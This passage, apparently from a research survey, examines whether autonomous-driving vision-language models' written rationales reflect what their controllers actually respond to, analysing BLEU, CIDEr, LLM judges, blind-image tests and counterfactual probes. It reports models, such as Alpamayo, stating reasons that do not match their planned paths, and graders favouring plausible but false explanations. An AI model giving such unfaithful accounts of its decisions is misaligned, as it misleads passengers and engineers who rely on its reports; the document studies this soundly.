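*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the strongest claim for shared networks, which is that producing the action and the rationale in the same forward pass (a single run through the network) eliminates potential mismatches between them. The paper's doubts about heat maps added afterward are well founded, since many of these maps stay the same even when researchers randomize the network's weights. But a single forward pass does not rule out a mismatch, as can be seen in a very small network.

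Suppose the control head and the text head read the same features in the same pass, and those features are two numbers, r and v. The number r is 1 if the light is red, v is 1 if a car has stopped ahead, and each is 0 otherwise. The control head brakes when v = 1, and the text head writes "because the light is red" when r = 1. If the recorded clips with a red light are exactly the clips with a stopped car, both heads fit the data perfectly. The sum of their losses can't show that they use different numbers, because neither loss depends on whether the heads use the same one.

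Sharing a network limits how far the generator's information can exceed the controller's. If the shared features contained v but nothing about the light, the text head could mention the light only by guessing from the stopped car. A separate captioning model, by contrast, can describe things the controller never detected. The limit is tighter if the researchers freeze the driving network first, as Kim and colleagues did, because the features then contain only what that network computes for driving, though the controller may still not use much of it. Under joint training, the sentence loss can push the network to represent the light, since workers mention lights so often. The generator can then name the light correctly even if the control head doesn't use that information.

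Joint training might also make the workers' reasons true of the model. Once the features represent the traffic light clearly, the control head can easily learn to respond to it, and will if this reduces its errors. The better action scores in BDD-OIA are consistent with this, especially if the recordings include some red lights with an empty road ahead. Researchers could check by changing the light in the image and measuring whether the action changes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor *ADAPT* reports such a test.

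Tests on newer models show that the written reason and the planned path can fail to match even when they are closely linked inside the model. In the Alpamayo models, the network that plans the path draws on the same backbone that writes the reason. Manalu and colleagues took scenes where the reason described a move to the left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. It did in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give. The measure may be too harsh on bends, where a car can shift left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. But the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 1 centimeter apart in Alpamayo-1.5, and bends alone seem unlikely to explain that.

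They also erased objects from the camera images and ran the models again. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object, so the words did depend on the image. However, the path did not always change to match the words. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason to move right. Without the truck, the stated action became a move to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed almost the same.

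*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* rewards faithfulness during training, which may reduce such divergence, but success is hard to measure. The reward gives faithfulness as much weight as path accuracy and correct format. A procedure based on Gemini, another AI model, then measures faithfulness, so the result depends on how well Gemini can judge it.

### Making the stated fact do the work

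*Seeing Is Not Steering* compares giving a planner information with making it act on that information. A vision-language model writes a sheet of facts about the scene, such as the color of the light and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The planner, Drive-JEPA, is frozen and proposes 32 paths. In one version, a trained component reads the facts and re-ranks the paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames of a difficult benchmark, which shows that it used them. However, the chosen path agreed with the fact sheet in only about half of the frames, and no one could trace a given choice to a particular fact. The facts did not detectably improve driving.

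In another version, a fixed rule removes every path that contradicts a stated fact, for example one that crosses the stop line at a red light. The planner then takes the highest-ranked path that remains. If the rule rejects the planner's first choice because the stated facts include a red light, then "because the light is red" is a faithful explanation of the change, even if the light is actually green. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40 percent of the 1,221 frames where the rule changed the planner's choice.

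The rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points. It scored 2.0 points higher than a control that changed the path in the same frames without using any facts, but the margin of error just includes zero, so most of the gain might have come simply from changing the path. The explanations also cover only the rule's interventions. When no path contradicts the fact sheet, Drive-JEPA chooses a path using its own scores. The sheet may list a red light in such a frame, but it is unknown whether the planner stopped because of it.

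## What BLEU, CIDEr and similar scores measure

Researchers usually grade a driving model's rationales with an overlap score, which rises as each rationale gets closer to the sentence an annotator wrote for the same clip. In 2025, Ling and colleagues still treated BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE as the standard scores for driving explanations, and many papers add METEOR.

BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation, ROUGE from text summarization, and CIDEr and SPICE from image captioning. In those fields, the people who write the reference texts know what the machine's text has to get right because they have seen the original sentence, document or photo. A faithful driving rationale has to describe how the controller made its decision, but BDD-X workers saw the street and not the controller.

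### BLEU on the red-light scene

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed the BLEU score to evaluate machine translation automatically. Its central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one (*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, 2002, with the same lead authors).

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference text. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a generator that writes "because" five times gets credit for one match. BLEU-4 combines the precisions for runs of one to four words:

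BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is the brevity penalty. It is 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the generated text, respectively.

In the red-light scene, the reference text is "because the light is red", but the controller responds only to the car ahead. A generator that repeats the reference has four precisions of 1 and scores 1, even though it gives the wrong reason for the controller's behavior. The true explanation, "because the car ahead stopped", shares two of its five words with the reference ("because" and "the") and one of its four word pairs ("because the"). It shares no run of three or four words, so two of the precisions are zero, which makes the score zero.

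"Because the light is green" misstates both the controller's reason and the color of the light. Its precisions for sequences of one to four words are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 0.2, and the fourth root of that gives a BLEU score of 0.67. The unfinished sentence "because the light is" gives no reason but scores higher. All its word sequences match the reference, so it is penalized only for brevity and scores e^(−0.25), or 0.78.

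Software that scores single sentences often avoids zeros by smoothing, for example by adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction from p₂ onward. The truthful sentence then scores 0.34, still far below the 0.75 for the sentence about the green light.

For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches across all sentences before dividing, so one truthful sentence lowers the score but doesn't reduce it to zero. Suppose ten clips all have the reference "because the light is red" and a generator repeats it for nine of them. If it gives the controller's true reason for the tenth, BLEU-4 is 0.92. If it writes that the light is green, BLEU-4 is 0.97. The true reason therefore lowers the score more than twice as much as the wrong color does.

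### CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE

*CIDEr* (2014) introduced a score for how well a caption matches the consensus of several human captions. It also uses runs of one to four words, but gives rarer ones more weight. The weight of an n-gram w in a sentence s is

g(w, s) = (share of w among the n-grams in s) × log (N / N_w)

where N is the number of clips and N_w is the number whose reference texts contain w. If every reference contains "because", the logarithm is zero and the word earns nothing. For each n, the weights of all n-grams form one list for the generated sentence, g(c), and one for each reference, g(s). CIDEr measures how closely these lists point in the same direction:

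CIDErₙ = average over the references of [g(c) · g(s)] / [‖g(c)‖ ‖g(s)‖]

CIDEr = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) / 4

CIDEr-D, the variant that Kim and colleagues used, multiplies the result by 10. It also adds defenses against "gaming", which means scoring highly with sentences that people judge to be poor (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015, *Microsoft COCO Captions*). One is a mild penalty for the wrong length, which lowers the score of a sentence that is one word short by only about 1.4 percent. Papers on BDD-X usually multiply by another 100, so an exact match scores 1,000. When two workers explain the same part of a video, their explanations score only about a tenth of the maximum against each other.

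METEOR matches words between the two texts, accepting synonyms, shared stems and paraphrases. Its score combines precision with the share of the reference that the generated text covers, minus a penalty for scattered matches. SPICE turns each text into a graph of objects, their attributes and their relations, and compares the graphs.

The table gives BLEU-4 scores and the single-word part of CIDEr for four sentences, each compared with the reference "because the light is red". The CIDEr column assumes a dataset of 1,000 clips, with invented counts for how many clips have each word in their references: "because" in all 1,000, "the" in 900, "is" in 500, "light" in 250, "car" in 200, "red" in 150, "green" in 100, and "ahead" and "stopped" in 50 each.

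| Generated sentence | True of a controller that responds only to the car ahead? | BLEU-4 | CIDEr₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| because the light is red | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| because the light is | gives no reason | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| because the light is green | no | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| because the car ahead stopped | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CIDEr penalizes the wrong color more than BLEU does, because "red" and "green" are rarer than the words around them. But both metrics rank the sentences in the same order, with the only true one last.

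### Identical sentences, different controllers

The ranking in the table depends on the annotator having named the wrong cause. Even when the annotator named the right one, any score that compares only a generated text with a reference text cannot show whether the explanation is true of the model. For example, one driving model's controller may respond only to the light and another's only to the car ahead, while both models produce "because the light is red". Both get the same score against the same reference, although the explanation is true only of the first model.

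This holds for any formula S. A larger test set does not help if the two models produce the same text for every clip, because the total then comes from the same pairs of sentences. CIDEr's rarity weights make no difference either, since they come from the reference texts.

Such a pair of models is easy to build from *ADAPT*, because its text head runs independently of its control head. Replacing the control head with one that predicts the same speed for every clip would not change the model's CIDEr score for reasons.

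If the generator takes the controller's features or output as input, changing the controller would often change the sentences, which could change the scores. But any difference in scores would depend on how closely the sentences match the annotators'.

Comparing texts can in principle measure faithfulness if the reference text describes what the controller being tested responded to. Suppose engineers build a controller that can detect cars but not traffic lights, and write the reference text "because the car ahead stopped" to explain its action. BLEU-4 then gives that sentence a score of 1 and "because the light is red" a score of 0. But this reference is valid only for that controller, and BDD-X uses the same reference texts for every model.

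### Could high scores still go with faithfulness?

The identical-text argument shows that a high score does not guarantee faithfulness, but the two could still be correlated. A network that detects traffic lights well can name them at the right moments and is also more likely to brake for them. Among the models people actually build, those with higher scores might therefore give more faithful explanations.

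One result in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* supports this view. The researchers rewarded one driving model for reasoning that matched an expert's and another for accurate paths. Gemini then compared each model's reasoning with the camera image and the planned path in about 20,000 scenes from Germany. It judged the reasoning fully consistent in 57.5 percent of cases for the first model and 43.4 percent for the second. Learning to match reference reasoning thus seems to have made the reasoning fit the scene and the action better. But the paper treats such consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model can write a fully consistent rationale and still compute its action without using it.

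Research on language models gives some evidence that explanations closer to human-written ones are not necessarily more useful or faithful. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) compared two models' explanations for common-sense questions. One model's explanations were clearly closer to the human-written ones, scoring 0.31 against 0.25 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them. But a separate classifier that read the explanations chose the right answer about equally often with either set (46.0 and 46.8 percent of cases). This result concerns usefulness, not faithfulness. Kunz and colleagues also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that BLEU does not correlate with a proposed measure of faithfulness, based on how much an explanation helps a classifier beyond the input alone.

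Researchers could test directly whether driving models with higher overlap scores give more faithful rationales, following the example of BLEU's early validation. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate 250 translated sentences, produced by three machine systems and two human translators. BLEU correlated with the ratings at 0.99 for judges who knew only English and at 0.96 for bilingual judges. A similar study of many driving models would measure by experiment how often each model's rationales name something that changes its action, then compare those rates with the models' overlap scores.

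Such a study would need scenes with red lights and an empty road ahead, and scenes with cars stopped at green lights, because in ordinary traffic a model can often be right just by naming the usual cause.

The study would also need more than one measure of faithfulness, because different tests can give quite different results. Besides inserting words into the input, Atanasova and colleagues built new inputs from the reasons in the model's explanations and checked whether the model still made the same prediction. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, this test flagged at most about a tenth of the explanations as unfaithful, while the insertion test flagged up to a third. On a dataset about sentences that defy common sense, each test flagged up to about 40 percent.

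Even a strong correlation might not last once developers train models to raise the score, because they can raise it in ways that have nothing to do with the controller.

### Raising the score from the language side

In *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze raised the score this way. They rebuilt Kim and colleagues' model, trained it on the 70 percent of BDD-X they could obtain, and changed only how it learned to produce language. They trained the generator to also predict each word's part of speech, and penalized it for misplacing the markers that divide and end a sentence and for producing empty filler in place of words.

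Neither change gives the generator any new information about the road or the controller. Yet BLEU for the reasons rose from 0.33 to 2.53 out of 100, and METEOR rose from 10.47 to 15.95. The BLEU increase is 7.7-fold, but it starts from a score near zero and amounts to only 2.2 points.

In one published example, the unmodified model wrote "because the road is", and the version with both changes wrote "because the road is clear", which matched the worker's reason exactly. The complete sentence is better for a passenger, but it isn't evidence that the controller kept going because the road was clear. The gain also fits what Papineni and colleagues observed in translation, where matches of longer word sequences tracked how fluent people found a text, and matches of single words tracked how well it conveyed the content.

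Kühn and colleagues also tested the model on data from SAX (Sense-Assess-eXplain), a project that recorded 9.5 hours of driving in London. The driver commented aloud on the driving while driving. Annotators used this commentary and their own judgment to label the road users in view and how much each had influenced the driver. Software turned these labels into sentences such as "Car is stopping because pedestrian is crossing on ego's lane", where "ego" is the recording car. These reference texts are probably closer to the driver's actual reasons than those in BDD-X, but they too describe a person's driving.

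On SAX, the unmodified model scored 41.11 for its reasons, about 125 times its score on BDD-X. Kühn and colleagues think the uniform sentences made the task easier, and that the more realistic reasons may also have helped. The tiny vocabulary of those sentences probably accounts for most of the difference. When the researchers looked at individual outputs, they found no perfectly generated reasons, and the weaker ones were mostly grammatical but had the wrong meaning. When they used only the penalties that had helped on BDD-X, the score for reasons on SAX fell to 32.95.

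### Agreement with human raters

Kühn and colleagues cite as a limitation that BLEU and METEOR mainly compare wording and compare meaning poorly. For example, "Because the queue in front isn't moving" and "because the car ahead stopped" give nearly the same reason but share only "because" and "the". This common complaint is weaker than the identical-text argument, because a better way of comparing meaning can solve the problem.

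The number of reference texts also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues scored new human-written captions for COCO photos against captions by other people. BLEU-4 was 0.217 with five reference captions per photo and 0.471 with 40, because more references give each new caption more chances to match. Most BDD-X clips have only one reference text for each action.

In *LingoQA*, Marcu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well automatic scores such as BLEU and CIDEr agree with people's judgments of answers about driving. The benchmark's questions cover what is happening in a short video, what the car should do and why. People rated the answers of 17 models, and the researchers compared each model's average rating with its automatic scores. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between the two is to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures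 how closely they agree on the models' ranking. Lingo-Judge is a classifier that the researchers trained to score the answers.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| METEOR | 0.891 | 0.876 |
| CIDEr | 0.878 | 0.853 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.988 | 0.941 |
| Lingo-Judge | 0.993 | 0.950 |

The overlap scores do fairly well here, though less well than the judges. However, these figures compare averages for whole models, and overlap scores can be far off for a particular model. People rated GPT-4V about as highly as the model Marcu and colleagues trained on their own data (56.6 against 57.1 percent), but GPT-4V's BLEU score was less than half as high (6.30 against 15.00 out of 100). GPT-4V had not trained on LingoQA's answers, so it had less chance to learn their phrasing. People who saw only one frame of the video also scored lower on BLEU than the trained model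 (10.64 against 15.00), although Lingo-Judge accepted 81.8 percent of their answers and only 60.8 percent of the model's.

### What LingoQA's judge can and cannot detect

Lingo-Judge is a small language model. Marcu and colleagues trained it on answers that people had marked as right or wrong. It receives the question q, a human answer y and the model's answer ŷ, and estimates the probability J that the model's answer is correct. Each test question has two human answers, and the higher estimate counts:

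S = max [J(q, ŷ, y₁), J(q, ŷ, y₂)]

Lingo-Judge's verdicts matched people's on 95 percent of answers it had not seen in training. It grades the full test set in about ten seconds, compared with at least 13 minutes for GPT-4. It is less reliable for answers in an unfamiliar style. It can rate long wrong answers highly, and the model Fuyu scored 45.4 percent when graded by Lingo-Judge but 17.7 percent when graded by people.

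Lingo-Judge, which Marcu and colleagues call a "truthfulness classifier", judges whether an answer agrees with a human answer about the scene. It does not receive the video or any information about a controller. If the two human answers for the red-light scene are that the light is red and that the car ahead has stopped, Lingo-Judge would probably accept either reason from any model, so a controller that responds only to the light or only to the car would get full marks whether the reason it gave was true or false. LingoQA doesn't test driving decisions, so a model can answer its "why" questions without having a controller.

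### GPT scores and newer judges

For DriveLM, Sima and colleagues send ChatGPT-3.5 the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask it for a numerical score. They intend this GPT score to complement SPICE by comparing meaning, which they think SPICE ignores. *SPICE* (2016) describes its method as focusing exclusively on meaning, but also states that the comparison doesn't use the image. The GPT score as Sima and colleagues describe it doesn't use the image either.

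DriveLM's other scores measure the driving by comparing the planned path with the recorded one, counting collisions and checking whether the model chose the recorded behavior. Since each score evaluates one output at a time, a model can do well on all of them even if its answers are unrelated to its path.

Evaluations from 2026 use newer language models as judges in much the same way. For *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), GPT-4o receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and returns a score from 0 to 1. For questions about risk, it also receives the labeled risk level and the answer's SPICE score. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses DeepSeekV3, which the researchers chose after comparing several judges with human verdicts on 100 responses. Its agreement with people was 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and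 has a maximum of 1. When the researchers repeated the grading five times, the results varied by less than one percentage point.

Agreement is lower for harder material. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) uses GLM-4.7 to grade answers about what would have happened under different circumstances. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average scores of three human annotators. The annotators used the same criteria as GLM-4.7, including causal consistency and physical plausibility, so the correlation shows that the model applies these criteria much as people do. It does not show whether an answer that meets them is faithful.

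Some grading criteria may work against faithfulness. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses the official grading script of the DriveLMM-o1 benchmark, in which GPT-4o-mini compares a model's response with human-written reasoning steps and a reference answer. One of the scores rates adherence to traffic rules from 1 to 10, and a response that promotes highly unsafe driving gets a 1 or 2. Suppose a driving model truthfully reported that it had stopped for the car ahead and would otherwise have run the red light. A safety engineer would need to know this, but GPT-4o-mini would probably give the report one of the lowest scores and give the false explanation "because the light is red" a much higher one.

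### Why a better judge has the same blind spot

If two controllers produce identical text, a judge that receives only that text and the reference has to treat them alike, even if it understands every sentence perfectly. Making the judge agree more closely with people does not help, because people who see only the text and the scene can't tell the controllers apart either. In the study by Kunz and colleagues, human raters more often judged explanations closer to the reference texts as giving valid reasoning (28.5 against 10.7 percent), but the classifier did no better with them.

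Giving the judge more information solves part of the problem. A judge given the camera image can reject a rationale about a light that isn't there, and one also given the planned path can detect when the rationale describes a stop but the path continues. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* gave Gemini both and had it check five kinds of consistency, such as whether the path fits the stated reason. For each kind, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases. In the red-light scene, however, the image and the braking are also the same for both controllers, so even this judge would have to accept "because the light is red" from either.

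Questions with short factual answers have a similar limit. *CausalDriveBench* asks yes-or-no questions about changed traffic situations, and notes that the answer alone can't show that the model's planned driving reflects its reasoning. So when the correct answer implies a change in driving, the benchmark also compares the model's path with a reference path made for the changed situation.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

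Turning the light green or removing the car ahead would immediately distinguish the two controllers. Two studies from 2026 changed either the scene or the model's written reasoning to see how this affected its actions. In October, Manalu and colleagues found that the planned paths of four models depended only weakly on their rationales, and noted that high scores for text and paths do not establish that the paths depend on the rationales. In July, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* reported how four models responded to hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, added to 66 street scenes. The best model's reasoning and path were both appropriate and in agreement in only five scenes (7.6 percent). The model trained to match expert reasoning did so in three (4.5 percent), no more often than the one trained for accurate paths. These counts are too small to rank the models.

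## How much models can say without using the scene

A fluent rationale can go wrong in at least three ways. In the red-light scene, a model may write "because the light is red" without using the image, since red lights are a common reason for stopping. It may use the image but name the wrong object, such as a pedestrian when the scene has only a light and a car. Or it may correctly name the red light even though its controller braked for the car ahead.

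Each failure needs a different test. Replacing the image with a black one shows whether the words depend on the scene. Comparing the named object with a labeled one shows whether the model named the right object. To learn whether an object mattered to the controller, researchers have to change the object and see whether the action changes. The experiments on DriveLM, DRAMA and BDD-OIA described below use the first two tests, and they show that some models ignore the image and some name the wrong object. This makes it more likely that models also cite real objects that had no effect on the action, but it doesn't show that they do.

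### Driving questions with black images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built the DriveBench benchmark to test whether vision-language models base their driving answers on the camera images. They asked 12 models 1,261 questions about 200 key frames from DriveLM. They tested the models with the original images, with 15 kinds of damaged images (such as fog, blur and missing frames), and with completely black images. A model that answers without seeing the scene is a blind baseline, and its score shows how much of the normal score requires no vision.

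In DriveLM, the answer to about 78.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement is "going straight", so a program can score well on them by always giving that answer. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues chose frames with a more even spread of answers, which makes guessing harder.

GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100, with points for the explanation as well as for correctness. The table compares GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with DriveLM-Agent.

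| Questions about | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, black | DriveLM-Agent, images | DriveLM-Agent, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what is on the road | 35.37 | 36.48 | 16.85 | 8.75 |
| what may happen next | 51.30 | 49.05 | 44.33 | 4.70 |
| what the car should do | 75.75 | 73.21 | 68.71 | 65.24 |
| the car's own next movement | 45.40 | 50.03 | 42.78 | 27.83 |

Ten of the 12 models are general-purpose. The other two are Dolphins, which had already been trained on BDD driving videos, and DriveLM-Agent, which Xie and colleagues trained on DriveLM's questions and answers. DriveLM-Agent therefore gives the most direct evidence of what models learn from human-written driving rationales.

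Without images, DriveLM-Agent lost almost 90 percent of its score on prediction questions but only 5 percent of its score on questions about what the car should do. The prediction questions ask, for instance, which objects the car should notice first, second and third, and a model without images has little information for answering them. There are only 61 of these questions, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The 600 questions about what the car should do include the DriveLM template that asks for an action and the reason for it. One reference answer says that the car should keep going at the same speed because there is no safety issue. That answer would fit many scenes, so a model can learn to give it without using the images.

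ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, gives a similar result. On the same 600 questions, DriveLM-Agent's score fell from 53.12 to 46.83 when the images were blacked out. GPT-4o scored 6.54 with the images visible, partly because ROUGE-L penalizes its long answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that training on DriveLM mainly taught the model the form of the answers.

### What the blind scores can and cannot show

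The GPT scores are stable partly because the judge is lenient. In one published case, the question was about an object in the back left camera, and the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B took the object for a stop sign, recommended stopping and scored 43. With a black image, it wrote that the object was probably a pedestrian or something stationary, close to the car's path, and recommended slowing down or stopping. GPT-3.5 gave this second answer 77 points, including 30 of the 40 available for choosing the right action, although the action was wrong and the pedestrian was invented. Similar scores with and without images therefore don't mean the answers were equally good. But leniency can't explain the ROUGE-L result, because that metric doesn't use a judge.

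A separate problem is that DriveLM-Agent may have been trained on the 200 frames. They come from DriveLM's training set, and Xie and colleagues don't mention leaving them out. Many questions identify an object by its camera and exact coordinates, so a model that saw such a question in training could recall the answer from the coordinates alone. It would still be answering without using the image, but its blind score would overstate how well it could guess about a new scene.

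Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge. On questions about whether an object is turning or going ahead, GPT-4o was right 59.0 percent of the time with images and 59.5 percent without. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50 percent both times because it always answered "going ahead", which was correct for half of the questions. But six of the 12 models, including DriveLM-Agent, lost at least 17 points when the images were blacked out, so ignoring the image is common but far from universal. Several fell well below the 33 percent expected from chance, perhaps because they no longer picked any of the options.

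A score that stays the same without images can also mean that the model never got anything useful from them. On questions about the car's own next movement, GPT-4o chose the right option 25.5 percent of the time with images and 24.0 percent without. Guessing at random would score 25 percent.

Results from damaged images are harder to interpret than results from black ones. In fog, people's accuracy on the turning questions fell from 93 to 33 percent, while GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 59 to 61 percent. People answered questions on only 15 of the frames. GPT-4o is unlikely to be seeing through the fog better than people do, since it did just as well on black images.

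### Where blind answers come from

Xie and colleagues attribute the blind answers to general knowledge and to clues in the questions. If a question places an object near the middle of the rear camera's image, the object is probably a vehicle following in the same lane, so "going ahead" is a sensible guess. Qwen2-VL 7B's blind answers varied with the camera and the coordinates, as expected if the model used such clues.

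The models' answers rarely mentioned that the scene wasn't visible. When Xie and colleagues named the type of image damage in the question, some models began answering that they couldn't judge from the image, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points. LLaVA-1.5 could often name the kind of bad weather in an image when asked, but still answered "going ahead". A passenger therefore can't infer from a confident explanation that the cameras were working.

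A model can answer many NuScenes-QA questions from their wording alone. The dataset has 460,000 questions about the same collection of drives that DriveLM uses, and its answers are short facts rather than rationales. *MMDrive* (2025) includes a comparison in which a model that receives only the questions gets 53.4 percent right overall. It does best on whether something exists (about 80 percent) and worst on counting (about 17 percent), where the wording offers little help.

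No one appears to have run a proper blind test on BDD-X. Xie and colleagues show that most of its actions are stopping or going ahead, and they infer that guessing would work well there too, but they didn't run their models on it. The nearest substitute is a baseline from Ben-Younes and colleagues that gives the same sentence every time, "because the light is red", and scores nearly as high as Kim and colleagues' unaligned generator. A stronger test would be to train a generator on BDD-X with black video, so that it learns only the stock reasons. The difference between its score and an ordinary generator's would show how much the video helps in matching the workers' sentences.

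### Tests from 2026

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on images damaged by glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. Two of the models were trained specifically for driving. DriveFusionQA answers questions about traffic scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5 also plans a path. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, the damage changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. On 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA, glare lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5 from 42.1 to 29.5 percent, and a partly covered lens lowered Alpamayo-1.5's from 50.0 to 43.6 percent. DriveFusionQA became slightly more accurate under all four kinds of damage, rising from 35.3 percent to between 36.3 and 37.7 percent.

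Mammen and colleagues conclude that models can still make some use of damaged images, which qualifies the findings from DriveBench. The drops on NuScenes-QA support this conclusion, because a model that ignored the images would have scored the same. The steady scores on the theory tests are ambiguous, because the models could have either made out enough of the damaged images or answered from knowledge of traffic rules. Tests with black images would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include any. It also didn't use DriveLM or BDD-X.

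Text can also override the video. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave models five front-camera frames and, in some trials, a written hint about the car's own speed. Accurate hints considerably improved the models' speed estimates, but the models did not reliably use the video to reject false hints. DriveGPT4 and RAG-Driver also receive the car's speed along with the video, so they may be relying on the speed data when they describe a car as slowing down.

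The same study used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Probes could often read the car's own speed easily even when the model's verbal answer got it wrong, so what a model writes can leave out information it has. The speed of other vehicles was only weakly present, although training for driving seemed to strengthen it. A reason such as "because the car ahead is slowing" depends on this information, but a model that lacks it can still write the sentence because the sentence is common.

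### Naming a hazard and finding it

DRAMA's annotators drew a box around the hazard they described, which lets researchers check whether a model identifies the right object. Malla and colleagues trained a model to write a caption and then predict the box from the caption generator's internal state. They scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shared with the annotators' box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1.

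| Hazard | CIDEr for the caption | Mean overlap of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 3.717 | 0.737 |
| pedestrian | 2.360 | 0.286 |
| cyclist | 1.912 | 0.271 |
| infrastructure | 6.480 | 0.109 |

Infrastructure here mostly means traffic lights, signs and construction cones. The model's captions match the annotators' most closely for these objects, even though this is where its boxes are furthest from theirs.

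Size accounts for much of this. As Malla and colleagues point out, the average infrastructure box covers only 1.02 percent of the image, against 8.46 percent for vehicles. In a square image 100 units wide, these would be square boxes about 10 and 29 units wide. If the model predicts a box of the right size but places it 5 units too far to one side, the overlap is

(10 − 5) / (10 + 5) = 0.33 for the infrastructure box

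(29 − 5) / (29 + 5) = 0.71 for the vehicle box

The same error lowers the overlap score far more for a small box. By this rough measure, the overlaps in the table correspond to a miss of about 8 units for infrastructure and a little over 4 for vehicles. So the model locates traffic lights less accurately than vehicles, but the difference is much smaller than the factor of seven in the raw scores. The model also reduces each image to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and an average infrastructure box fills two of them. That may be enough detail to tell that a light is red, but too little to draw a tight box around it.

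The high caption score also reflects how little infrastructure captions vary. Malla and colleagues report that these captions average about 11 words, compared with 17 for vehicles, and use only 268 different words. They don't describe motion or include a "why". There are fewer ways to describe a red traffic light than a vehicle, so a model that has recognized one will often match the annotator's wording.

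DRAMA's scores show that a caption score is weak evidence of whether a model can locate what it names, but they don't prove that the model mentions traffic lights it hasn't seen. Learning to predict bounding boxes raised the overall CIDEr only from 3.583 to 3.724.

Individual outputs give better evidence that a model has picked the wrong object. In one scene, the annotator marked a red traffic light, but the model chose a vehicle farther away. In another, the model added "because of green traffic light" to its caption, though the annotator had given no reason. Malla and colleagues count this as good reasoning, but without an annotated reason for comparison, they could judge only that it suited the scene.

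*UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with larger models. It extended DRAMA's captions and compared several vision-language models on captions and boxes. Video-LLaMA wrote better captions than Shikra (a CIDEr of 229.5 against 204.7, on a scale multiplied by 100) but located the hazards less well (a mean overlap of 42.8 against 50.3 percent). For small objects, the paper's own model, which adds a high-resolution view of the last frame, reached an overlap of 31.0 percent, while all the competing models were between 7 and 10 percent.

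UniDrive's captions don't depend on the model having learned to show where the hazard is. When Gao and colleagues trained it without boxes, its CIDEr fell only from 277.5 to 276.1. Its overlap dropped to zero because it no longer produced any boxes. The captions do depend on the image, since removing the high-resolution view lowered CIDEr to 238.2.

In both of UniDrive's published failures, the model named a plausible object that was in the scene but wasn't the one the annotator had marked. It named a pedestrian on the sidewalk instead of a sedan stopped at the roadside, and a large parked vehicle instead of a pedestrian in the car's lane. Gao and colleagues suspect that the model is biased toward objects that are moving, large or close. They also note that annotators may disagree about which hazard comes first. That may make the sedan a debatable choice, but overlooking a pedestrian in the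 lane is harder to excuse.

The choice of object also matters a good deal for the text, as Ling and colleagues found when they gave their model the annotators' boxes. They had reduced the captions to a fixed pattern of object, status and position, so better phrasing could improve them little. Much of the unaided model's error presumably came from choosing the wrong object.

### Right action, wrong concept

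BDD-OIA allows a stricter check, because some systems built on it derive the action from named concepts by a fixed rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses a simplified version with three concepts, "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian". Its rule for stopping is

pedestrian OR red light → stop

and the car goes if the light is green and nothing requires a stop. The network has to recognize the concepts, but during training it receives only the correct action. The table shows three ways in which it could fill in the concepts.

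| In the scene | Intended concepts | Swapped | Merged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| both | both | both | red light | stop |
| green light, nobody in the road | green light | green light | green light | go |

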